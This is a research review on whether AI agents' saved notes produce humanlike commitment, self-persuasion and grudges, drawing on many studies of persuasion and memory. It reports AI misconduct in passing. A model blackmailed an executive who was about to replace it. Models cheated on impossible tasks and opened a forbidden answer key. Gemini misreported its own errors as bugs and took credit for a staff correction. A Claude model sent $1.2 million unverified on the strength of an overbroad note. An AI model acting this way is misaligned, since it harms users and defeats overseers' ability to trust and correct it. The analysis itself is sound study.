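A model that defends its own side in a debate writes more for that side than one that only responds to a persuader. If writing these arguments makes a model even slightly less likely to change its view, comparing the two tasks might show the effect. GPT-5 changed its view less often after debates than after any of the five persuasion techniques the researchers tried, but DeepSeek V3.1 changed its view more often after debates than after any of the five. The opponents' arguments also differed between the two tasks, so we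 can't learn much from either result.

The research task is the closest to an agent keeping notes, because the model chose what to look at and wrote it up, but it changed stated views the least. The researchers suggest that, partly for copyright reasons, research agents collect short excerpts and write short summaries, while the reading task put whole books in the context. So a model's own summary may be less persuasive than a book because it is shorter. A fairer test would compare the model's summary with an equally long one by someone else.

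These percentages compare a model's answer after a task with its first answer, and some answers would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice. GPT-5's 1.7% after research suggests that such changes are rare in its stated political views. They may be more common for the moral dilemmas, risky requests and tool choices. After research, five of the six models changed their tool choices more often than their stated views. The models may have acted on what they read without saying so, or their tool choices may just be less consistent.

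It is also unclear whether arguments caused the changes or whether the general tone of the text was enough. For each of ten political questions, Geng and colleagues blacked out the most relevant sentences in the reading material. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, both in full and with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. The researchers take this as a sign that the broader framing matters more than the specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text seems to have been enough by itself.

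### Do models show dissonance unless someone builds it in?

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) set out to use language models to simulate the classic experiments on attitude change. Each simulated participant ran on Gemma 2, an open Google model, and had a personality and invented memories. A separate program, called the game master, described each scene and determined the results of the participants' actions.

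The researchers built one kind of participant for each of three theories. The version based on Festinger's theory follows a fixed series of steps. Suppose a participant, Priya, has spent half an hour turning pegs, and an experimenter offers her 5 dollars to tell the next person it was fun. The program has the model summarise her situation, list her relevant attitudes and beliefs, and look for contradictions. If it finds an important one, the program records that Priya feels discomfort. The model then writes three ways to resolve the contradiction, such as deciding the task was not so bad, and picks the most plausible. The program saves that resolution in Priya's memory, where it can affect what she does later.

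Another version follows self-perception theory and leaves out discomfort. Before the participant acts, the model answers three questions about her behaviour. The remaining version follows a theory that dissonance arises only when something threatens a person's view of herself as moral or competent.

All three versions reproduced the usual results of Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment, an experiment on choosing between similar items, and one in which people expect to have to eat a worm. Since all three did, the simulations can't show which theory is right about people. Without any of these added steps, Gemma 2 showed no attitude change in any of the experiments.

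Lehr and colleagues added no such steps and still saw GPT-4o's ratings move, but they used a different model and a different task. GPT-4o had just written a whole essay about the man it was rating, while a participant in the boring-task experiment only has to tell someone that the task was enjoyable. A few sentences of praise may be too little text to change a later rating. The simulated participants also had a personality and a past in their context, which may have kept their answers stable.

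Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until they were stable, so the success of the other versions is not evidence that language models are naturally prone to dissonance. In early versions, for example, every participant came to the laboratory from the same café, and some experienced dissonance because sitting in a café did not suit their personality. The researchers then let each participant come from a more fitting place. They are open about these adjustments and consider them part of their method, because the changes reveal conditions that the original theories left out.

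The more useful lesson for AI agents is that such a pattern takes little to build. In the version based on Festinger's theory, an attitude changes when the program saves a sentence that explains away a contradiction. A developer who told an agent to look for contradictions in its notes and save a resolution would be building something similar, even if the underlying model had no tendency of its own to explain contradictions away.

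### Are a model's own arguments special?

The clearest finding from these experiments is that one-sided text changes a model's answers, whoever wrote it. None of the experiments shows that a model's own arguments change its answers more than equally good arguments by others. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models short arguments for one side of each of 30 political, historical and religious questions. In most of the tests, the models became more likely to agree with that side, even though they had not written any of the arguments during those conversations. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, so the models were responding at least partly to the content.

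In some of these tests, the prompt listed the arguments in a paragraph, and in others it presented them as a dialogue in which the model had already agreed with each one. If models tend to stick to what they have supposedly accepted, the dialogue should have worked better. It did in seven of ten comparisons where the models had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree". But when they had to answer a direct question with "yes" or "no", the dialogue usually worked no better than the list and sometimes much worse. Agreement in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 13% to 60% with the list, but only to 17% with the dialogue. A record of having agreed does not seem to have a consistent effect.

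The best evidence on a model's own arguments comes from the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, in which models read arguments they had written for wrong answers in an earlier session. Even when the arguments did not say who wrote them, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97% of its correct answers after reading them. Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model, abandoned 18%. Longer arguments were no more effective on average. An agent that rereads a one-sided case from its notes is in a similar position, and some models could be badly misled.

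The researchers also had models read one another's arguments. How often a model gave up a correct answer depended much more on which model was reading (77% of the variation) than on which had written the argument (12%). Some models are thus much easier to persuade than others, but these figures don't measure whether models are especially easily persuaded by their own arguments. When the researchers picked the most effective argument for each question from all the models, the share of answers that changed was up to 24 percentage points higher than with the reader's own arguments. This suggests that a model's own arguments are often not the most persuasive ones available to it, although the comparison favours the other models because the best of several arguments will usually beat a single one.

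The design that Greenwald and Albert used with students would give a clearer answer. Two models would each write arguments for the same wrong answers, and in new sessions both would read both sets, unlabeled. Suppose the first model gives up 50% of its correct answers after reading its own arguments and 40% after reading the second model's, while the second gives up 35% after reading its own and 30% after reading the first's. Each model gives up more answers after reading its own arguments, so the first model simply writing better arguments can't explain the results. The advantage of a model's own arguments is 10 points for the first and 5 for the second, or 7.5 on average. Repeating the test with true and false authorship labels would then show how much further difference it makes to tell a model that it wrote the arguments.

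## Can an agent dwell on a grievance?

An agent's notes may contain a one-sided complaint about someone, such as a user or another agent. In people, a complaint can grow because remembering it brings back the anger, and anger leads them to interpret new events more harshly and remember the complaint more often.

Each step has a possible counterpart in an agent. The agent opens a file with a saved complaint, or its software loads the file automatically, which takes the place of remembering. Hostile words in its context take the place of anger and may make its next words more hostile. It then reads an ambiguous new event with the complaint in front of it. It may also search its notes for similar incidents, and a search for "unfair" will mostly turn up more complaints. For the grievance to grow between sessions, the agent has to save a stronger complaint, or the next session will start from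 the old one.

Here is an invented example, in which an agent writes code and a human reviewer decides whether to accept it.

| Session | What the reviewer does | What the agent saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a change for lacking tests, which are in another folder | "Reviewer rejected my change without looking at the tests." |
| 2 | Asks the agent to split a large change in two | "Reviewer keeps finding reasons to block my work." |
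| 3 | Takes a day to reply | "Reviewer is hostile. Avoid sending them work." |

The first complaint is fair. The request in session 2 is routine, and an agent with empty notes would probably just split the change. In session 3, the agent searches its notes for "blocked", finds an entry about a different reviewer who was slow in the spring, and counts that too. From then on it avoids the reviewer, so it has no chance to find out it was wrong.

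The agent wouldn't need anything like anger to get from the first note to the last. It could do so by saving only its interpretations of ambiguous events, as people do in Fryer and colleagues' model. Summarising could have a similar effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how saved memories can drift in meaning and intensity when an agent repeatedly condenses them. For example, "rejected one change" might become "often rejects changes", and later "rejects my work".

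One way to tell a mood from a mistaken belief is to see whom it affects. A belief about the reviewer should change only how the agent deals with the reviewer. The insulted students in the hot-sauce experiment also punished somebody else. If an agent were curt with an unrelated user just after reading its complaint, that would look more like a mood.

The example combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a model's tone follows its context, that an error persists because the agent wrote it down, and that hostility grows with each rereading.

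### Does a model pick up the tone of what it reads?

There is good evidence that distressing text in a model's context often affects its later answers. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at that moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and scores range from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no other text in its context. When each item followed a 300-word, first-person account of a traumatic experience, it averaged 67.8, which counts as high anxiety in people. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered the average to 44.4. Neutral texts had much less effect in either direction.

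The researchers gave GPT-4 each item separately, pasting in the whole account again every time. The model carried nothing over from one item to the next, so its anxiety could not build up. What looks like a lasting state came from reading the same text 20 times.

It is also unclear whose anxiety GPT-4 was reporting. After reading a first-person story, the model may have answered "I am tense" as the narrator. The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor. They tested only one model, from 2023, and measured anxiety rather than anger.

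Having one's work rejected repeatedly is closer to a grievance. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of its results scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. When the researchers replied "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting the answers, Gemma's scores did not rise.

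The researchers also ran something close to a test of rereading, in which they hid Gemma's earlier replies but left the rejections visible. On the puzzles, only about 14% of replies scored 5 or more for frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were visible. In another version, they quoted the whole history in a single message, with labels such as "Previously you responded", and Gemma's replies showed about as much frustration as in a normal conversation. A stored note also reaches a model as quoted text, so it might have a similar effect.

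But hiding the replies removed Gemma's failed attempts along with its emotional language. Gemma may have sounded calmer because it could not see how often it had failed. Testing this would require a version of the experiment that kept the failed calculations and cut only the distressed language.

Gemma also mostly blamed itself, apologising at length for its performance. When another model tried to provoke various negative emotions, Gemma showed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models tested, but not more anger. Gemini Flash came closest to resentment when it said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

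Developers can train much of this away. Brief training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut Gemma's share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. A normally calm agent might therefore still pick up the tone of a distressed note.

### Does the frustration last?

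Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers repeatedly, then sent it a neutral message. Its replies again showed almost no frustration, even though the rejections and its own apologies were still in its context. So a complaint in the context is not always enough to affect the tone. The new message also has to give the model some reason to return to it.

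The model's scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings did stay raised after the neutral turn, so a calm tone doesn't prove that the earlier rejections no longer affect it. Jhaveri and colleagues also gave Gemma chances to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told not to use. How frustrated Gemma sounded did not predict whether it would break a rule, but measurements of its internal activity did.

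The effect did not spread to a different task. After being rejected, Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors. This is some evidence against a general mood. It is a weak test for hostility, though, because an arithmetic problem doesn't involve another person the model could be rude to.

### What happens inside the model?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted the pattern of activity typical of each one. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a programming task that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and faded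 once the model found a way to cheat.

The researchers could also strengthen a pattern artificially. In one test, the model had a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of the model did so 22% of the time, and strengthening "desperate" or moderately strengthening "anger" raised the rate. When "anger" was strengthened a lot, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A pattern that works somewhat like anger can therefore change what a model does. These experiments don't show that reading an old complaint would activate the pattern strongly enough to change the model's behavior.

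Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood. The patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, even when the emotion is someone else's. The "desperate" pattern also became active when the model read another person's desperate email. But earlier text can change how the model processes later text. In one comparison, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" pattern was weaker during the party description when the user had said the marriage was hard.

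A complaint at the top of an agent's context could affect how the agent reads a neutral request in the same way. This isn't necessarily a bias. A party thrown by an unhappy couple probably is a less happy event, and a request from a reviewer who has been unfair before may deserve a second look. The effect becomes an error if the model gives the earlier complaint too much weight.

Other researchers doubt that these patterns show that a model has emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried a similar analysis on simple word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the words that appear near each other. It reproduced most of the evidence that emotion concepts can be detected in a model's activity. The results from strengthening the patterns remain, but *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that even those could reflect concepts the model uses to predict text.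 The paper also says that showing an agent has an emotion of its own would require finding internal structure that tracks the agent's own history. The rise of "desperate" after each failure is some evidence of such structure, but the model might respond similarly to a story about somebody else's failures.

Some developers have tried to build the missing step, in which a feeling returns along with a memory. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), software adds an emotion pattern back into the model's activity when the model recalls an event. At one strength, this improved the model's decisions but disrupted half of its output. *Sentipolis* (2026), which builds characters for social simulations, tests for "emotional amnesia", such as a character reacting neutrally to something that used to upset it. The need for such a test suggests that a character's grudge may not last.

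### False beliefs that survive in notes

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model, while playing an old Pokémon game, became fixated on an item that the game doesn't have. The item was tea, which players of later remakes have to bring to a thirsty guard who is blocking the way. According to the report, the worst cases of this kind involve "context poisoning", where false statements get into the agent's saved goals and summary and can take a very long time to undo.

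Saved text probably prolonged some of these errors, but nobody ran the same game without it. Gemini presumably got the tea error from text about the remakes in its training data, so it might have made the error again even with blank notes. To test this, someone would have to delete the error from the notes and see whether it came back.

The richest record of an agent's complaints comes from AI Village, a public project in which models pursue open-ended goals for weeks, each with its own computer and memory. In 2025 its agents competed to sell merchandise. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. In AI Village's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent blames "a cascade of system failures", but an editor's note explains that most of these were its own mistakes. Tekofsky's *What did we learn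 from the AI Village in 2025?* says that Gemini had logged the errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. This resembles session 2 of the invented example, with software in place of the reviewer.

Gemini later blamed people as well. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe a chess tournament in which it reported "game-breaking bugs" on the last day. When the staff told it to do its best with workarounds, it accused them of not taking the report seriously and quit. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming proof of an intelligent adversary inside the system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that other agents talked it out of this theory in nine minutes. The correction was still in its memory a week later, so notes can preserve a correction as well as an error, but Gemini went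 back to blaming bugs.

A saved correction can itself be wrong. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that a staff member told Gemini 3 Pro that its supposed bugs were probably its own mistakes. Once the evidence confirmed this, the model wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs by itself, without mentioning the staff member.

### Has anyone seen hostility grow with rereading?

Gemini 2.5 Pro went from complaining about bugs in 2025 to describing an intelligent enemy in 2026, which looks like a growing grievance. It also kept misclicking all that time, and having new failures to explain could have made it more suspicious even if rereading its old complaints had no effect. Tekofsky points out that the project has only one copy of each model, with one memory, so we can't tell whether a fresh copy would have changed in the same way. Kozobarich and Horwitz, enthusiasts unconnected with the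 project, say their account is far from rigorous.

The same agent also went through something like the invented example without forming a grudge. In November 2026 it joined a programming project, and four of its proposed changes failed in a row. The project's leaders then made it work with another agent as its reviewer. In its memory file, shown on AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the agent blames its own "initial overconfidence" and calls the episode the true beginning of its engineering career. The account is rather flattering to the agent, but it isn't hostile to the reviewer.

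The closest controlled evidence comes from *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which agents played games that reward mutual trust. Agents with a long record of past play, nicknamed "grudge-holders", cooperated less than partners with a very short one. The record's contents mattered more than its length, so saved reports of other players' bad behaviour can make an agent less cooperative. But agents with longer records also had more evidence about the other players, and new rounds kept adding to it.

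None of these studies had an agent reread and rewrite one complaint while nothing new happened, so there is no direct evidence that rereading alone makes an agent more hostile. That remains a guess based on the other two claims. Experiments, mostly on a few models, support the claim that tone follows context. The evidence that writing an error down makes it persist comes mainly from observing agents at work.

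### Notes do not intrude

Even if an agent's complaints grew over many sessions, someone could object that the agent was not ruminating, because rumination is hard to stop. A diarist who ruminates keeps brooding even when she would rather think about something else, whereas an agent retrieves its notes because a task calls for them and does not think about anything between sessions.

This is right about agents that search their notes only when they need something, but less clearly right about agents whose software loads a file at the start of every session. A complaint in that file will reappear even if it has nothing to do with the day's work, and more reliably than an unwelcome memory comes back to a person. But it reappears because a developer set up the software that way, not because the agent is upset, and it can be stopped by deleting one line, which a diarist can't do with a memory.

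Agents sometimes get stuck repeating themselves within a session. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) uses the word "rumination" for a model's habit of going over the same reasoning again, which it does more on harder problems, but this repetition need not involve distress. In AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro posted almost identical messages saying "I will wait" hundreds of times. In one of them, according to AI Digest, it wrote that it was in a loop and could only get out by acting, then repeated that it would wait. The loop was hard to stop, but Gemini was repeating a plan to do nothing rather than a complaint about anyone.

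## Where does the comparison between people and agents fail?

An agent can stick to a judgment, come to believe a case it has argued, or keep complaining about someone without any of the causes that make people do these things. For each mechanism, the table lists the human cause, whether agents share it, and what else could lead to similar behaviour.

| Mechanism | What drives it in people | Does an agent have that driver? | What could produce similar behaviour without it | Evidence in agents |
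|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A wish to seem consistent, to others and to oneself | Not clearly. A private file has no audience, though some models do mark their own messages internally | Taking "you said this" as a sign that an answer is reliable, or simply continuing earlier text | Good within a conversation, thin for stored notes |
| Self-persuasion | A one-sided search for reasons, and a better memory for one's own arguments | The search, yes. The memory, only if the agent saves the arguments | One-sided text sways a model whoever wrote it | Good that arguments sway models, none that their own sway them more |
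| Rumination | Anger and bodily arousal, which keep bringing the event back to mind | No body, and no sign so far of a lasting mood | Software that loads a complaint into every session, and a model that picks up its tone | Fair for tone, in a few models. None that hostility grows with rereading |

A missing cause doesn't rule out the behaviour, but it should change how strong the behaviour is and what would stop it.

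### What should make the effects weaker

In Denson's model of rumination, bodily arousal helps keep the diarist angry. An agent has no body, so no arousal carries over to make it irritable in a session that doesn't load the complaint it wrote.

An agent also has little reputation to protect in a private file. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students stuck to what they had written on an unsigned sheet because the sheet felt public. If only later sessions read an agent's notes, nobody else will see the agent change its mind. An agent has more reputation to protect in notes that users or other agents can open, but that audience would matter only if the agent had some tendency to try to look consistent.

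People and agents differ most in what happens when someone deletes their notes. A diarist who burns her diary still remembers what was in it. People often keep relying on a claim even after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the experiment described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning and reading tasks before the final test. The researchers wanted any passing effect of who had made or withdrawn a claim to wear off, so that they could measure participants' lasting understanding of events.

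If someone deletes a claim from an agent's notes before a session starts, the agent doesn't have to resist the claim, because no trace of it is in the context. If someone adds a correction instead, the claim stays in the context next to the correction.

Deleting a note doesn't always undo its effects. If a developer has trained the model on sessions that contained the note, the claim may have changed the weights. Deletion also leaves behind anything the agent derived from the note. In the invented example of the hostile reviewer, someone could delete "Reviewer is hostile" and miss "Avoid sending them work" in another file. The agent may also make the same mistake again, even if nothing from the note remains.

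### What should make them stronger

People's anger fades, and so does their exact memory of what they wrote. After a month, a diarist may recall only that she was annoyed with someone. An agent that opens a year-old complaint gets the original wording, however harsh. But exact storage can also preserve doubt. If the agent wrote "about 60% sure", it will still find that a year later, whereas a person might remember only the conclusion.

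The diarist can also compare her entry with years of ordinary lunches with her colleague. An agent starting a new session usually has only its notes on the reviewer. *Manufactured Confidence* illustrates the problem with agents that had to decide whether an employee, Alice, could have access to various resources, when their memory wrongly listed her as an administrator. When the researcher told the agents not to trust the memory, they almost stopped making wrong approvals, but only by referring decisions to someone else, which they also did when the memory was correct.

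Three of the models then got a second source, a directory of who had which permissions. All three made every decision correctly without referring any. The directory was always right by design, so this is a best case, but it suggests that an agent with one doubtful note needs something to check it against more than a warning.

A diary usually has one reader, whereas a developer can start hundreds of copies of an agent from the same notes. Suppose forty copies read "Reviewer is hostile" and each mentions the hostility in its report. A manager reading the reports may conclude that forty agents had trouble with the reviewer, which is the diarist's double counting on a larger scale. Sharing notes also makes errors easier to fix, because one correction to the file reaches every copy that reads it from then on, whereas forty people who had heard the same rumour would each need to hear the correction.

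### Would an agent recognise its own note?

Much of the evidence that models stick to their answers comes from conversations in which the earlier answer appears in the model's own turn. Kumaran and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. A stored note may not be labelled as the model's own.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this label in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They presented each of 150 short, neutral descriptions, with identical wording, as a message from the model, from the user and from the system (the slot for a developer's instructions). In 13 of 25 open models, the internal activity for messages labelled as the model's own was distinct from the activity for the other two.

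When Li and colleagues asked who had written the message, only seven models could pick out their own, and all seven were among the 13. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. The researchers then removed the internal mark by editing the activity directly, and the models they edited no longer claimed their own messages. When they added the mark to a user's message, the models became more likely to claim that message, though the size of the increase varied widely between models.

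The researchers had supplied all the texts, so the models were recognising a label, not their own writing. The label can be superficial. Qwen3.8-27B's software normally adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 79% to 10%.

When an agent saves a note, the text loses the label that marked it as part of the agent's own turn. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which notes came back in a user's message, under a heading that identified them as the model's memory and a line that said they came from earlier sessions. With Anthropic's memory tool, an opened note comes back as tool output. In either case, the agent may still learn from the surrounding words that the note is its own.

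It is unclear whether telling a model that it wrote something is enough to change how it treats the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge work more favorably when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that explicitly stating authorship does little by itself. But in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, telling models that they had written an argument in an earlier session made them more likely to give in to it. In the Qwen models, this effect shrank with size, from 19 percentage points in the smallest to 3 in the largest.

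These results may differ because having once argued for another answer is some reason to doubt the current one, but having written a piece of code is little evidence that the code is safe.

An agent probably can't recognise an unlabelled note as its own by the style. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models did poorly when asked whether they had written a text, and that only four or five ever named themselves as the author. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' claims of authorship depended heavily on surface cues. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts at programming tasks than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts.

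*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can compare text in their own turn with traces of what they had been about to write. This may help a model recognize its own writing within a session, but those traces are gone in a later session. A diarist, by contrast, knows her own handwriting and may remember writing the entry.

So the experiments on conversations probably overstate how attached an agent will be to a stored note *because* it wrote the note. They are less informative about the effect of the note's content, which can mislead any reader.

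Most of these tests also cover facts or opinions, not goals. An agent can't check a saved goal such as "finish as fast as possible" against the record and can only consider whether it still applies.

### Notes applied too widely

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents failed to ask that question. The researchers gave Claude models small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and saved a note for later sessions.

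In a new session, with the note loaded, the model faced a simulated task with much more at stake. Each task's details included a good reason to check with the user before acting. The table shows how often the models went ahead without checking in 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. "Transcript" means the model had the full text of the original chore instead of its note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
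|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had saved the note "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When a user later asked it to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, it sent about 1.2 million dollars to an account that nobody had verified. It did this in all ten attempts with the note and in none of the ten without it.

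The model recorded a user's request too broadly and then followed the record, and reading it once was enough. This doesn't require commitment, self-persuasion or rumination, since the model had no judgment of its own to defend and no grievance. Each model read its own notes, so authorship may have contributed to the effect, but the same rule from a human manager would probably have done similar damage.

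Wording the notes better would solve only part of the problem. Another model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than the user's instruction. But in one comparison, fairly narrow notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. The transcripts, which recorded exactly what the user had said, also made every model less careful. The models therefore overgeneralised both when they wrote notes and when they read them.

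The same thing happened with goals. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", the models wrote 575 notes, and only 32 of them tied the priority to the chore at hand. Most turned it into a standing goal. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking the user in more than half of the later tasks where it should have asked. This is some of the most direct evidence that notes can spread a goal to other tasks, but the goal came from a user and did not grow stronger from one session to the next.

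The effects of notes about feelings and working habits also carried over to other tasks. With notes from conversations in which distressed users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. With notes from users who had complained that feedback was too gentle, Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. With notes from honest repairs to outdated software tests, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of attempts at a set of impossible programming tasks, up from 29%, while Fable 5 hardly changed.

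People overgeneralise too. Liang and colleagues mention that in anxious people, fear learned in one situation can spread to safe ones. But they also cite research showing that people generalise less as situations become less alike. By contrast, the notes from coding chores did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding tasks, with a difference of at most 9 percentage points in any model, and a rule without conditions applies equally to both.

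Liang and colleagues wrote the later tasks so that the notes would not fit them, and they scripted the conversations. Their figures therefore show that agents can make this mistake, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

### Forgetting why a claim was doubtful

A note can also record a claim without the reason to doubt it. *Manufactured Confidence* tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Both were given a passing remark that Alice had been promoted, in five different wordings, and each time both recorded as fact that she was an administrator. A system that saved the conversation word for word kept the statement as a passing remark.

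This can cause trouble even when nobody lies. In some of the tests, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role, in a session that the memory product had no access to. The product kept the old claim, with nothing to show that it was out of date, and the agent approved about seven in ten of her requests.

People can come to believe a claim they once doubted when they remember it without their reason for doubting it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Suppose Tom tells the diarist that her colleague, whom he has never liked, takes credit for other people's work. She dismisses this because it comes from Tom. Two months later she remembers the accusation but doesn't think of Tom, and she half believes it.

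*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. An army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues first thought that people forgot where a message came from. But in later experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so the researchers proposed instead that the source had stopped coming to mind along with the message.

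*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". The researchers found it mostly when people learned the reason to doubt a message after the message itself, not before. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis supports this. They also found that the effect was stronger when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression, and when people were able and willing to think about the message.

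People can also lose track of a source without becoming more convinced. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), people at first rated product claims much lower if they came from advertisements rather than product testers. The source mattered far less in a later test, but the average rating fell. Warnings about fake news may wear off in a similar way, according to *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021), which is a problem if a reader sees the same story again without the warning.

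In the sleeper effect, people start by distrusting the source and lose that distrust over weeks, but in *Manufactured Confidence* the source had little effect on most of the agents even when it was stated. Adding "a user states" to the claim that Alice was an administrator clearly reduced wrong approvals in only one of five models. "Probably" worked much better and eliminated wrong approvals in both Claude models, but on most models "reportedly" was no better than a flat statement.

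A person can't choose which part of a message she will forget, but a developer can intervene in what an agent keeps, because most of the damage happens at one known moment, when a model rewrites the message as a note. In one test, telling the model to keep the speaker's doubts in the note cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%.

### Keeping several conclusions at once

*Belief Memory* proposes a larger change. When a connection to API X failed, the agent would save two explanations, "API X has failed" and "API X is limiting requests", each with its own probability, instead of the single note "API X failed". It would get both when it looked up API X.

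When new evidence supports a conclusion, the system raises that conclusion's probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), where e is the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1. If p is 0.5 and e is 0.4, the new probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The probability can never pass 0.99, and it falls when evidence supports a rival conclusion. The system did better on average than other memory designs in tests with long conversations and simulated household tasks.

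The diarist could write "undermining me, 60%; simple mistake, 40%", but she can't ensure that she'll remember the innocent explanation every time she thinks of the guilty one. An agent's developer can write software that retrieves the innocent explanation whenever the agent retrieves the guilty one.

The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, so the agent can count the same evidence twice. If it rereads its record of a failed connection and counts that failure again, the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.82 although nothing new has happened. The probabilities also don't have to add up to 1, so the agent could assign 0.7 to each of two incompatible explanations.

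### Could a model copy the behaviour without its cause?

One might object that these differences don't matter much, because language models learn from human writing, in which people defend what they have said and their grudges grow. A model could reproduce these patterns without having a reputation or a body.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk. If an agent writes hostile notes and then avoids a reviewer, the agent's lack of a body doesn't help the reviewer. The effect of choice on GPT-4o in the essay experiments by Lehr and colleagues may be an example of such copying.

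A model that copies human writing copies how people describe themselves, which can differ from how they behave. For example, a grudge that lasts twenty years is more useful to a novelist than one that fades within days. If agents learn about grudges from such writing, experiments on real people will be a poor guide to how quickly an agent's hostility grows or when it stops.

The remedies would also differ. Distraction gives a person's anger time to fade, but an agent that works on something else for a week will find the complaint in its notes unchanged. However, brief retraining removed nearly all of Gemma's frustrated replies, and people have no comparable treatment.

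Such behaviour may also come from sources other than human writing. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages internally, while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not. They suggest that the mark forms when developers train models to work as agents, because such work rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from everything else it reads. If so, some models may learn which text is theirs through practice rather than imitation. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing one model before and after such training.
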